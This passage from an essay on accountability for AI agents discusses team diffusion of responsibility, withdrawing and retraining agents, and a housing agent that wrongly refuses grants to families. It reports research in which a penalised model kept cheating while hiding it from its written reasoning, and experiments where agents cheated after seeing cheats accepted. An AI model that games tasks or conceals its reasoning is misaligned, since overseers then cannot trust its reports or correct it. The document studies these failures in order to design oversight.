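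The teams' main problem was diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix a danger they found. Differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling each of them that they were personally responsible for safety. Across the models, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points, though it did less for two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety document written by the manager for the whole team, and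 raised the share by about 32 points. In a second task, recommending news articles, the combination again worked best, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. The study covered only Claude models.

Appointing a safety lead gave one agent a clear duty and enough authority to carry it out, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. The agent faced no penalty for failing. This supports Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues' view that giving an agent a responsible role can be useful even if blaming it is not. An office with several agents should therefore make one of them responsible for checking the final decision, and a person should be accountable for whether this arrangement works.

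### What retraining and withdrawal achieve

Withdrawing an agent protects people whether or not the agent cares about being withdrawn. If the provider disables every copy, none can refuse another family. Punishing one human officer does not stop another officer from making the same mistake.

If the transport secretary suspects that a vehicle has broken a traffic law or no longer meets the standard, the British Act allows its authorisation to be suspended while officials investigate. Since one authorisation can cover a whole type of vehicle, one vehicle's suspected offence could stop thousands of others from driving themselves. It would be unjust to suspend a thousand human drivers because one of them ran a red light, but it can be reasonable to suspend vehicles that run the same software, because the others may do the same thing.

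Withdrawing the agent can also harm families who were about to receive money, because they may have to wait while officers take over the work. It might be enough to stop the housing agent's refusals and let it continue making grants.

Retraining can change how every copy of an agent behaves without relying on fear or memory, but it can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. Vaid cites research by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. A retrained agent therefore needs a new test of its behaviour, because its own account of its reasons is not enough.

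Sometimes a smaller repair, such as starting a new conversation, is enough. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The restart removed most of the bad influence, and no employer can do the same with a member of staff.

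None of these measures compensates the family or gives it an explanation for the loss of its home. But withdrawal costs the provider revenue, which gives the provider a reason to test the next version more carefully. If the provider caused the problem, a fine can add to that incentive, but it should be charged to the provider rather than to an account in the agent's name.

A withdrawn agent should return only on the same terms as a new one. When the British transport secretary changes an authorisation, the new version must be one the secretary could grant from scratch. For the housing office, this would mean testing the retrained agent, with the filter and the officers in place, on old tax records, foster-care payments and recent job losses before it refuses anyone again.
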